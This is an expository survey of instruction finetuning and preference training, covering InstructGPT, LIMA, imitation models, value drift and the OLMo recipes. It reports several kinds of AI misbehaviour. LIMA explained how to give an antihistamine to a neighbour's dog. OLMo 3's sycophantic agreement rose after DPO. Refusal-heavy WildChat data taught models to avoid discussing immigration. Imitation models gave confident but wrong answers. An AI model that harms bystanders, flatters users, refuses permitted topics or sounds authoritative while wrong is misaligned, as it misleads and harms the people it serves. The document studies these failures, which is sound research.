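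Those two figures combine the effects of several differences. FLAN and T0 contain different tasks from those customers brought, and their example answers differ from what a labeler would write. InstructGPT also had a second stage of training, on comparisons, that the other models lacked.

### How researchers built FLAN and T0

Both collections date from 2021 and reuse datasets that language researchers had built for particular tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Each entry becomes an instruction with an answer. As with Super-NaturalInstructions, researchers hoped that training a model on many tasks would help it with new ones.

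Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 types of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Instructions for classification tasks ended with a list of the permitted answers. To test the model on one type of task, they left every dataset of that type out of finetuning. With no worked examples in the prompt, their 137-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Its scores rose as they added more types of task to the finetuning data, and had not levelled off when they had no more types to add.

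Sanh, Webson and colleagues introduced T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They also used 62 datasets, but 36 contributors wrote the templates and were encouraged to vary the style. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. They scored all of these datasets by accuracy. When a task offered several answers, they counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its choice, so the model didn't have to write anything.

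On the measures their creators chose, then, both collections worked well. Those measures did not include whether a person would have liked the answer.

### The test on customers' prompts

Ouyang and colleagues finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's 1.2 million examples, and separately on a sample of about a million from the largest version of T0. Each time, they kept the version trained on 896,000 examples because their reward model scored it highest. The FLAN model's reward scores stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

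The demonstration-only model learned from 12,725 prompts with answers. For InstructGPT, labelers also ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, and the researchers then ran RLHF on 31,144 prompts. The test prompts came from customers with no prompts in the training data, who submitted them through the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models.

On these prompts, labelers rated the FLAN and T0 models, finetuned on nearly a million benchmark examples, above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 given a prefix that encouraged it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find that prefix.

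Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can grade, mainly classification and question answering, with some summarisation and translation. But when labelers sorted the customers' prompts by type, classification and question answering made up only about 18%. Open-ended generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, and brainstorming another 11.2%. Second, existing datasets can't easily cover the range of things people ask for.

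The first reason is related to the objections to the likelihood loss. Those objections hardly apply when the only permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe", because there is one right answer and no better or worse way to phrase it. FLAN and T0 therefore consist largely of the tasks for which imitation has the fewest drawbacks, while customers mostly asked for other kinds of tasks.

Preference and benchmark scores can also move in opposite directions. SQuAD is a reading-comprehension benchmark that scores the overlap in words with a reference answer. GPT-3, the model labelers liked least, got 64.3 out of 100 with no worked examples. The model trained only on demonstrations got 57.7, and one trained with plain RLHF got 43.7. Continuing to train on GPT-3's pretraining text during RLHF raised the score to 59.9, with little effect on labelers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues call this version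 InstructGPT. Part of the drop from GPT-3's score may come from fuller answers that share fewer words with a short reference.

Customers had written the test prompts for earlier models in the InstructGPT series, which could have favoured InstructGPT. The researchers therefore repeated the main comparison, without the FLAN and T0 models, on prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3. The results hardly changed, although the largest InstructGPT model did slightly worse.

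### Chatbot use and benchmarks since 2022

The 57% comes from people on a waiting list for a developer tool, so it is a poor guide to how people use chatbots now. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger sample of about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted one message from each conversation by topic.

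By the middle of 2025, about 29% of messages to ChatGPT asked for practical guidance, 24% for help with writing and 24% for information. The share asking for information had risen from 14% a year earlier, and the share asking for help with writing had fallen from 36%. About two thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise rework text the user supplied. Requests for new text, which dominated in 2022, therefore made up only about a tenth of use.

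This partly undercuts the 2022 argument, since benchmarks test questions of fact well. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish such questions from practical guidance. In their example, the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are the same whoever asks, but a workout plan has to fit the person's goals and fitness. A program can check the times against a list, but there is no such list for the plan. Guidance and writing together still made up about 53% of messages. That is close to the old 57%, but the categories and the users are different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

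The mix also depends on whose conversations a study counts. *How People Use ChatGPT* excludes business plans and programmers who use the models through other software, which helps explain why only 4.2% of its messages are about programming. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyses the Australian part of a public collection of chatbot conversations, puts writing at 33% and practical guidance at 15%, the latter about half the global share it compares against.

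Studies that start from the benchmarks also find a mismatch. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) lists six capabilities that people use in practice. It finds no benchmark metric for two of them, reviewing someone's work and structuring data, and weak coverage of summarisation and generation. On climate change, *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds that benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want knowledge they can apply and structured explanations.

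Even when the task is the same, users phrase it differently than benchmarks do. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 requests that programmers typed to coding assistants with 1,229 problem statements from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% were as bare as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. A model that does well on detailed bug reports may do worse when it has to work out what the programmer left out.

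These later studies look at benchmarks as tests, whereas Ouyang and colleagues trained models on benchmark tasks. The later studies support the claim that graded tasks still differ from ordinary requests, but they don't show how a model finetuned on a current public collection of instructions would compare with one trained on preferences.

### Dividing the gap

The demonstration-only model helps separate the effect of the choice of tasks and answers from the effect of training on comparisons. Against this model, FLAN won 29.8% of the time and T0 won 26.8%. All three models started from GPT-3 and learned by the likelihood loss, so the difference must lie mainly in what they imitated. Ouyang and colleagues describe FLAN and T0 as slightly worse than the demonstration-only model, which understates the difference, since each lost more than 70% of the time.

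A shortage of data can't explain why the FLAN and T0 models lost, either. They had about 70 times as many distinct examples as the demonstration-only model. That model went through its data 16 times, but even counting those repeats, the FLAN and T0 models trained on more than four times as many examples.

InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the same demonstration-only model. This part of the gap points to the comparison stage.

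The Bradley-Terry model puts both steps on one scale. A win rate of 73.4% corresponds to a score difference of 1.01, and the demonstration-only model's 70.2% against FLAN corresponds to 0.86, so the two steps look about equally large. But if the scores add up as the model assumes, their total of 1.87 implies that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. Labelers preferred it only 78% of the time, and the stated margins of error are slightly too small to explain the difference. T0 shows the same pattern, with 88% predicted and 79% observed. Labelers' preferences may not fit a single scale, or the separate tests may have differed. The figures are good evidence that both steps matter, but not that each accounts for half of InstructGPT's advantage.

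There are also several reasons to doubt that the 73.4% measures comparisons alone. One is where the prompts came from:

| Training prompts used for | Written by labelers | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| RLHF | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in the demonstration data, because OpenAI needed instructions before it had a model that customers would send them to. Many of these prompts repeat one instruction with different worked examples. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts in the comparison data and all of those for RLHF. The comparison stage therefore added real requests as well as judgements. Customers also supplied the test prompts, so some of InstructGPT's advantage may come from training on similar prompts.

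The demonstrations were also short. Their median length was 18 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. For example, when given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, the labeler simply named nine ingredients. InstructGPT's answer starts with a stray baking instruction, then lists ingredients with quantities, most of which it made up. Some people would find quantities more useful, and others would notice that the recipe never mentions a pound of beef. A model trained to imitate short answers gives short answers, and labelers may have preferred InstructGPT partly because it said more. Ouyang and colleagues did not correct their win rates for length, although this was done in the summary experiment.

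The researchers also started InstructGPT from a different finetuned model than the demonstration-only one it beat. Its starting model had gone through the demonstrations only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. They found that InstructGPT's performance did not seem sensitive to this choice, so it probably matters little.

The researchers used the reward model to choose which versions of the demonstration-only model, FLAN and T0 to keep. Those models therefore also benefited slightly from the comparisons used to train the reward model, and InstructGPT might have won by more without that benefit.

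FLAN and T0 did worse than the model trained only on demonstrations, but this gap does not isolate the effect of task choice either. The same team wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so a model that imitated the team's style had an advantage on any task.

Ouyang and colleagues could have tested the comparison stage better by having labelers write demonstrations for the customers' prompts used in RLHF, finetuning a model on those demonstrations, and comparing it with InstructGPT. LIMA later tested how well a model could perform when finetuned only on about a thousand carefully chosen demonstrations.

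### Worse loss, better ratings

While training the demonstration-only model, Ouyang and colleagues found that likelihood loss and human judgement diverged. The loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after one pass through the data and then rose, which normally means that a model is memorising its training examples and training should stop. But labelers' ratings and the reward model's scores kept improving with further passes, and the final model was trained for 16. Another OpenAI team had noticed the same thing a year earlier when training models to summarise books.

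Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the model's favourite next word matches the labeler's in four cases out of five. After one pass, it gives its favourite a probability of 0.6 and, in the remaining case, gives the labeler's word 0.05. The average loss is

$$0.8\,(-\log 0.6) + 0.2\,(-\log 0.05) = 1.01.$$

After more passes it has grown more confident, and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.005. Now the average is

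$$0.8\,(-\log 0.9) + 0.2\,(-\log 0.005) = 1.14.$$

The loss has risen because it heavily penalizes the model whenever the labeler chose an unexpected word, but readers don't see that penalty. When the model writes by sampling, it now picks its most probable word 90% of the time instead of 60%, so its answers contain fewer odd words. If its most probable words are sensible, the answers get better. Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether this happened in their model, but the arithmetic shows that the two results are compatible.

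The finding is evidence against using likelihood loss to choose between models, since a developer who did so would have stopped training after one pass through the data and shipped a model that people liked less. Ouyang and colleagues write that they selected models by the reward model's score because it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

This finding doesn't count against training by imitation. Each of the 16 passes trained the model to lower its loss on the training demonstrations, and labelers liked the results. More training on demonstrations helped even after the loss on new ones had stopped being a useful guide, and the researchers needed judgements of quality to discover this.

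### Forty labelers in place of the users

All these win rates depend on about 40 contractors OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test that included ranking answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own choices. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American.

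Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. What this means for the results depends on why they disagreed. Suppose there was a better answer in every pair and each labeler independently spotted it with the same probability $q$. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726,$$

which gives $q = 0.84$. A model that was better on every prompt would then win only about 84% of the time, and InstructGPT's 73% to 79% would be close to the ceiling. But labelers may instead have disagreed because they wanted different things. The data can't settle this, because for reasons of cost only one labeler judged most of the comparisons.

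To check whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the labelers who trained it, the researchers hired a second group who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. These labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and ranked the models much as the original labelers had. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and of labelers in the group left out 69.6% of the time.

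InstructGPT's advantage doesn't depend on the particular people who trained it, because a second group of labelers agreed with them. But both groups came from the same two suppliers and did the same kind of paid work, so their agreement is weak evidence about what customers would have chosen.

The researchers also told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness for most tasks in the final evaluations. The win rates therefore reflect a somewhat different balance of these criteria from the one InstructGPT learned.

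Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers also had to guess what customers wanted. The labelers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, but they could also misread prompts that seemed clear, because they did not know what a customer was building or who would read the answer. A customer who wanted nine ingredients to paste into an app could have sent the same request for a list as one who was about to go shopping. Customers took no part in the ratings, so they could not say which answer would have been useful.

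## LIMA: how far a thousand good examples go

InstructGPT beat a model trained only on demonstrations, but those demonstrations were short, and labelers had made up most of the prompts. Better demonstrations might have made the comparison stage unnecessary. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case for this. They finetuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter language model, on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. People often liked the resulting model's answers at least as much as those of the leading chatbots of the time.

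### Choosing the examples

The team took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote the other 200 examples themselves. They wanted the prompts to be as varied as possible and the answers to all share the style of a helpful assistant.

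LIMA selected highly rated questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. It excluded answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. LIMA has no reward model, but the site's users had voted on these answers, so their preferences helped decide what the model learned to imitate.

The researchers also used their own judgement to decide when to stop training. As training went on, the model's perplexity on held-out answers (a measure that rises and falls with the likelihood loss) got worse, while ChatGPT's ratings of its answers got better. Ouyang and colleagues had seen the same divergence. Since they couldn't rely on the loss, the LIMA team read answers to 50 prompts and chose a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

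To find out what made the examples work, LIMA trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT rate its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the average rating by half a point over an unfiltered set of the same size. Filtered Stack Exchange data also beat wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve the ratings.

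Zhou and colleagues conclude that quality and variety matter more than quantity. The evidence for quality is a little circular, because the filters selected answers that read like an assistant's and the grader was also an assistant. The evidence for variety comes from comparing two sites that, as the paper acknowledges, differ in more than the variety of their questions.

### LIMA against the chatbots of 2023

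The main test used 230 prompts written by members of the research team and 70 from a Reddit forum. Labelers saw two answers to each prompt, imagined they had written the prompt, and chose the better answer or marked neither as significantly better.

LIMA's answer was better or equally good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. Labelers strictly preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons with it. LIMA's percentages count ties in its favour, so they are not comparable with InstructGPT's win rates. With 300 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about six points.

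LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMA model finetuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with answers generated by DaVinci003. This is the only comparison in which both models had the same pretraining, and it compares one set of demonstrations with another. The other models started from different pretrained models, which may explain why LIMA lost to GPT-4 and why it beat DaVinci003.

The paper shows that a thousand demonstrations can produce a competitive assistant, but it leaves open whether preference training would improve that assistant. Testing this would require applying preference training to LIMA and comparing the result with the original model, and the paper has no such experiment.

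The researchers also graded 50 answers themselves and rated 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 as failing to do what the prompt asked. LIMA did worse in conversation, because its training examples were all single exchanges. In 6 of 10 test conversations, it stopped following the prompt within three turns. Adding just 30 example dialogues to the training data reduced the failures from 15 of 42 answers to 1 of 46.

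Responses to harmful requests were harder to fix with examples. The training set had 13 demonstrations of fully or partly declining such requests. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer.

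### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their result with what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Finetuning would then mostly teach style, which a model can pick up from a few examples. The 30 dialogues fit this account well, because they are enough to teach a model that users want conversation but far too few to teach it how conversation works.

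The hypothesis does not settle whether demonstrations or comparisons teach that style better. Preference training also reweights answers a model could already give, so a reader could accept all of the hypothesis's claims about pretraining and still expect training on comparisons to improve LIMA.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* what can go wrong when labelers judge a model trained on style. At the time, many developers were finetuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claiming to have nearly matched ChatGPT. The researchers finetuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters in the same way, using conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT.

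The first results impressed the researchers. About 70 labelers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But their ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added more training data. On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

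The scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics covered by Wikipedia, were:

| Finetuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation works for a narrow task but does not transfer a stronger model's general abilities. Format may explain part of the pattern, because the benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Training on chatty answers makes exact matches less likely, while training on thousands of answers a few words long makes them more likely. So the model may not have lost knowledge when its score fell from 20 to 15, or gained much when it rose to 27.

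The imitation models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the model with the most imitation data 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged that 57% of LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, using an overview, a numbered or bulleted list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right, but the imitation model's is completely wrong.

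Labelers who lack expertise in the subject or time to check can easily miss such errors. GPT-4 showed the same trends when it judged the answers, so replacing people with a model did not help. The study also left out programming prompts because labelers couldn't reliably assess them.

LIMA's labelers had the same difficulty. They chose the answer they preferred, and the paper reports no benchmark of factual accuracy to compare with their choices. Some of LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 may therefore come from answers that only sounded as good. However, LIMA's size is a reason to expect it to be more accurate than the imitation models. It was five times the size of the largest of them, and Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model improved accuracy much more than additional imitation data did.

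Like the LIMA authors, Gudibande and colleagues think that a model gets its capabilities in pretraining and that light finetuning mostly helps it use what it knows. The two papers differ on how much a favourable human rating proves. This difference also matters for preference training, because a reward model fitted to the same labelers' choices would learn to reward a confident tone.

### Tests of the hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

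*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines "superficial" knowledge as whatever a pretrained model can do after only its last layer is retrained. That layer converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token. Retraining it was enough to make a model safe and less toxic, but the model still scored below a fully finetuned one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. By this definition, finetuned models learn some things beyond style.

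Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that useful knowledge may be easy to reach by some route other than the last layer. They measure how much information it takes to get a given performance out of a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the complexity as

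$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \big\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \big\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is a computer program that can use the model, and $\operatorname{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many difficult tasks need only a short program once the program has access to a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute this minimum, but any program that reaches the target puts an upper limit on it. The researchers built three kinds of programs, which contain either a prompt with a few examples, a set of examples for finetuning the model, or a small set of additional weights. They compressed the examples with the model itself, so that a text to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the likelihood loss in different units. An example to which the pretrained model already assigns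 a high probability therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The programs were very short. Without help, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, to 72.2%. A program the size of a photograph raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

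The new definition also answers an objection from Lambert and others, who took the hypothesis to predict that performance should level off after a few examples and found that it often keeps improving. Under this definition, a task can need very little information for a good score and a great deal for an excellent one.

This answer requires a weaker hypothesis. No program the researchers tried got the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, above 58.4% on GSM8K, while the developers' finished model reached 82.8%. The developers had included GSM8K's training problems in their data, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a gain of 24 points is hard to reconcile with the original claim that capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining.

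The main experiments tested mathematics, translation scored against a reference, and instruction following that a program can check. None involved asking people which answer they preferred. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results therefore support the view that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, but the experiments didn't test whether a few demonstrations are enough to please users.

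### Where a model's stances come from

On contested questions, users may care about the position an answer takes as well as its style and accuracy. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracks these positions through both stages of training. Its test has 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answers each question five times. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic (here, immigration), opposes it or stays neutral. These probabilities, averaged over a topic's questions, are the model's expressed values on that topic, and the drift is how much they change during a stage of training. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

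Demonstrations changed these values quickly. The researchers finetuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. When they finetuned the same model on Alpaca instead, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both changes reflect the data, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

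In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals the chatbot had given the original users, rather than balanced answers. A developer who chose WildChat for its realistic prompts would also have trained the model to avoid discussing immigration, whether or not the model's users wanted that.

The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy, to two widely used comparison datasets. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, which is fair for most of their figures. But on the UltraFeedback dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

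Bhatia and colleagues think the drift was small because the two answers in a typical pair take nearly the same position and differ in length, tone or writing style. A comparison can only teach a model about differences between the answers. To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one set of models to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. For the Llama model finetuned on WildChat, the probability of the preferred position changed as follows:

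| Method | Immigration: support preferred | Immigration: opposition preferred | Abortion: support preferred | Abortion: opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

With DPO, comparisons could clearly override what the model had learned from demonstrations. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO shifts a model only partly toward the preferred position when that position was rare after finetuning. The immigration figures fit this, but on abortion the model shifted almost completely to opposition.

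They attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and found larger drifts when they weakened it. But DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times higher than PPO's or SimPO's, and this may explain some of the contrast in the table. PPO did have large effects on models finetuned on Alpaca, where it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. That figure may be unreliable, because the paper prints identical drifts for a Llama and a Qwen model, and at least one set must be a mistake.

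A Google DeepMind team saw a similar pattern in Gemini. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) traced most of the model's safety-related traits to pretraining and instruction finetuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team did not want to extend this finding to other models.

Even if demonstrations have this much influence, choosing them carefully, as the LIMA team did, may not be enough to control a model's behaviour. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. A developer can't always tell from the individual examples what a model will learn from them.

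### What later stages add in open recipes

Developers who publish their full recipes use far more than a thousand demonstrations. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe for OLMo 3, describes it as finetuning on 2.1 million demonstrations, followed by DPO on 150,000 pairs of answers. After DPO, OLMo 3 is also trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and the model gets a reward if the answer is correct.

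For the previous generation, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives scores after demonstrations and after DPO on several datasets. Two of those datasets are TuluDPO and UltraMix, a mixture that the study put together itself:

| Benchmark | After demonstrations | After DPO on TuluDPO | After DPO on UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.6 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
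| GPQA (expert science questions) | 27.1 | 27.9 | 29.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 38.9 | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 37.0 | 37.6 | 38.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48.6 | 56.0 | 58.2 |

All six benchmarks measure correctness against fixed answers, not what people prefer. Most scores rose by three points or less, as one would expect if knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. The large gain on TruthfulQA fits Rafailov and colleagues' argument that a model should know about a misconception without repeating it, although the scores alone can't show that this is the reason. The choice of comparisons also affects the scores. For example, DPO on a dataset of code preferences lowered the ARC-Challenge score to 52.5.

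*Olmo 3* (2025) tests whether the comparison stage is still useful when a later stage rewards correct answers directly. The developers ran 1,000 steps of training with verifiable rewards on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one that had gone through DPO and one finetuned only on demonstrations. Both improved. The demonstration-only version came close to the other on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but did not overtake it on any benchmark tested.

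This does not show that human preferences make a model more accurate, because most of OLMo 3's preference pairs were made without judging the answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers made 125,000 of the pairs by taking the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, assuming that the larger model's answer is better. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged the candidates.

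The same study measured sycophantic agreement, or how often a model goes along with what a user has said. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate more than doubled after DPO. Training only on the pairs from the large and small Qwen models led to a higher rate than training on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged. So a model can become more agreeable during preference training even when no labeler has rewarded flattery. The higher rate persisted through training with verifiable rewards, perhaps because checking solutions to mathematics problems does not train a model to contradict users.

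## Card games and puzzles: memorised answers under changed instructions

Researchers can use verifiable rewards to compare instruction finetuning with reinforcement learning on tasks that don't involve preferences. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models under one set of instructions and tested them under another. Further finetuning made the models worse under the new instructions, while reinforcement learning made them better.

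Chu and colleagues concluded that finetuning tends to make models memorise trained answers and repeat them when the instruction calls for something else. Later studies have reproduced this failure but mostly attribute it to the demonstrations rather than the likelihood loss.

### Making 24 under two rules

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that combines their values into 24, using each card exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Every prompt includes the rule that applies.

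One hand in the paper has an ace (worth 1), a three, a king and a six. With the king worth 10, a solution is

$$3 \times 10 - 6 \times 1 = 24.$$

With the king worth 13, that equation would come to 33. A correct one is

$$(13 - 1) \times 6 \div 3 = 24.$$

The model has to read the rule and then do a calculation with a number it never had to use in training. If it fails at either step, it loses the hand, and the success rate doesn't show which step failed.

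Chu and colleagues first finetuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the old rule. They then finetuned one copy of this model further and trained another with reinforcement learning (PPO), using the same amount of computation for each. Each finetuning demonstration listed the cards and their values and then gave a correct equation, with no reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own equations and a program scored them. The model earned 5 points for a correct equation. It lost 1 point for an equation that used the right cards but did not equal 24, 2 points for one with a number not on the cards, and 3 points for any other illegal equation. After a wrong answer, the model was told it had failed and could try again, up to five attempts in all. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

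In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through the streets of New York. During training it turns with compass commands such as "northeast". In the test it has to use commands such as "slightly right", which the prompt lists. Both tasks also had versions with images. The results under the new instructions were:

| Task | Starting model | After more finetuning | After reinforcement learning |
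|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

One of the printed failures shows what went wrong in navigation. The directions began "First, turn right to face northwest", and the permitted commands included "right" but no compass points. The model answered "northwest". It chose the correct turn but used a word from its training instead of a permitted command.

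### How much the results support

Finetuning does large damage, but the benefit of reinforcement learning is modest on the card game, where the model still failed 85% of hands under the new rule. The benefit also depended on retries. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule by about half a percentage point with only one attempt, and by six points with ten.

The navigation figures measure single-step accuracy, and routes average about ten steps. If errors were independent, a model with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete about 43% of ten-step routes, compared with 12% for the starting model. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

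The 1.3% figure is surprisingly low, since "forward" and "stop" mean the same thing under both sets of commands. A possible reason is that the printed routes all begin with a turn, and in the example above the wrong turn ended the run. A model that used the wrong words for turns would then rarely reach a forward step.

The card prompt also contradicts itself. As printed in the appendix, the new-rule prompt gives face cards the values 11, 12 and 13, but its answer template still includes the line that face cards count as 10. A model that counted a king as 10 was therefore following part of the prompt. If the researchers used this prompt in the test, the results understate how well the models could follow a consistent rule.

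Chu and colleagues tested whether better demonstrations would help. They finetuned a model on examples whose prompts included earlier mistakes and the program's messages about them, which is closer to what the model encounters in the test. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from finetuning itself and not from its data. But these examples varied the attempts and kept the rule the same, so the model could still learn the answers without using the rule stated in the prompt.

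The paper does not recommend dropping finetuning. Every run that applied reinforcement learning directly to the Llama model failed because the model wrote long, unstructured answers that the program could not score. It also failed on a navigation model that had been finetuned too much and started with a step accuracy below 1%. Reinforcement learning needed a starting model that could already produce answers in the right format and still responded to the instructions.

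### The fake environment

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card experiment with two other models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They finetuned the models on 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' demonstrations. Their prompt avoids the contradiction by giving the same card values in the rule and the answer template, but the failure still appeared.

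The study also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Training used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test puzzles were no harder, but their commands were letters, digits or a mixture of symbols, and the prompt explained what each one meant.

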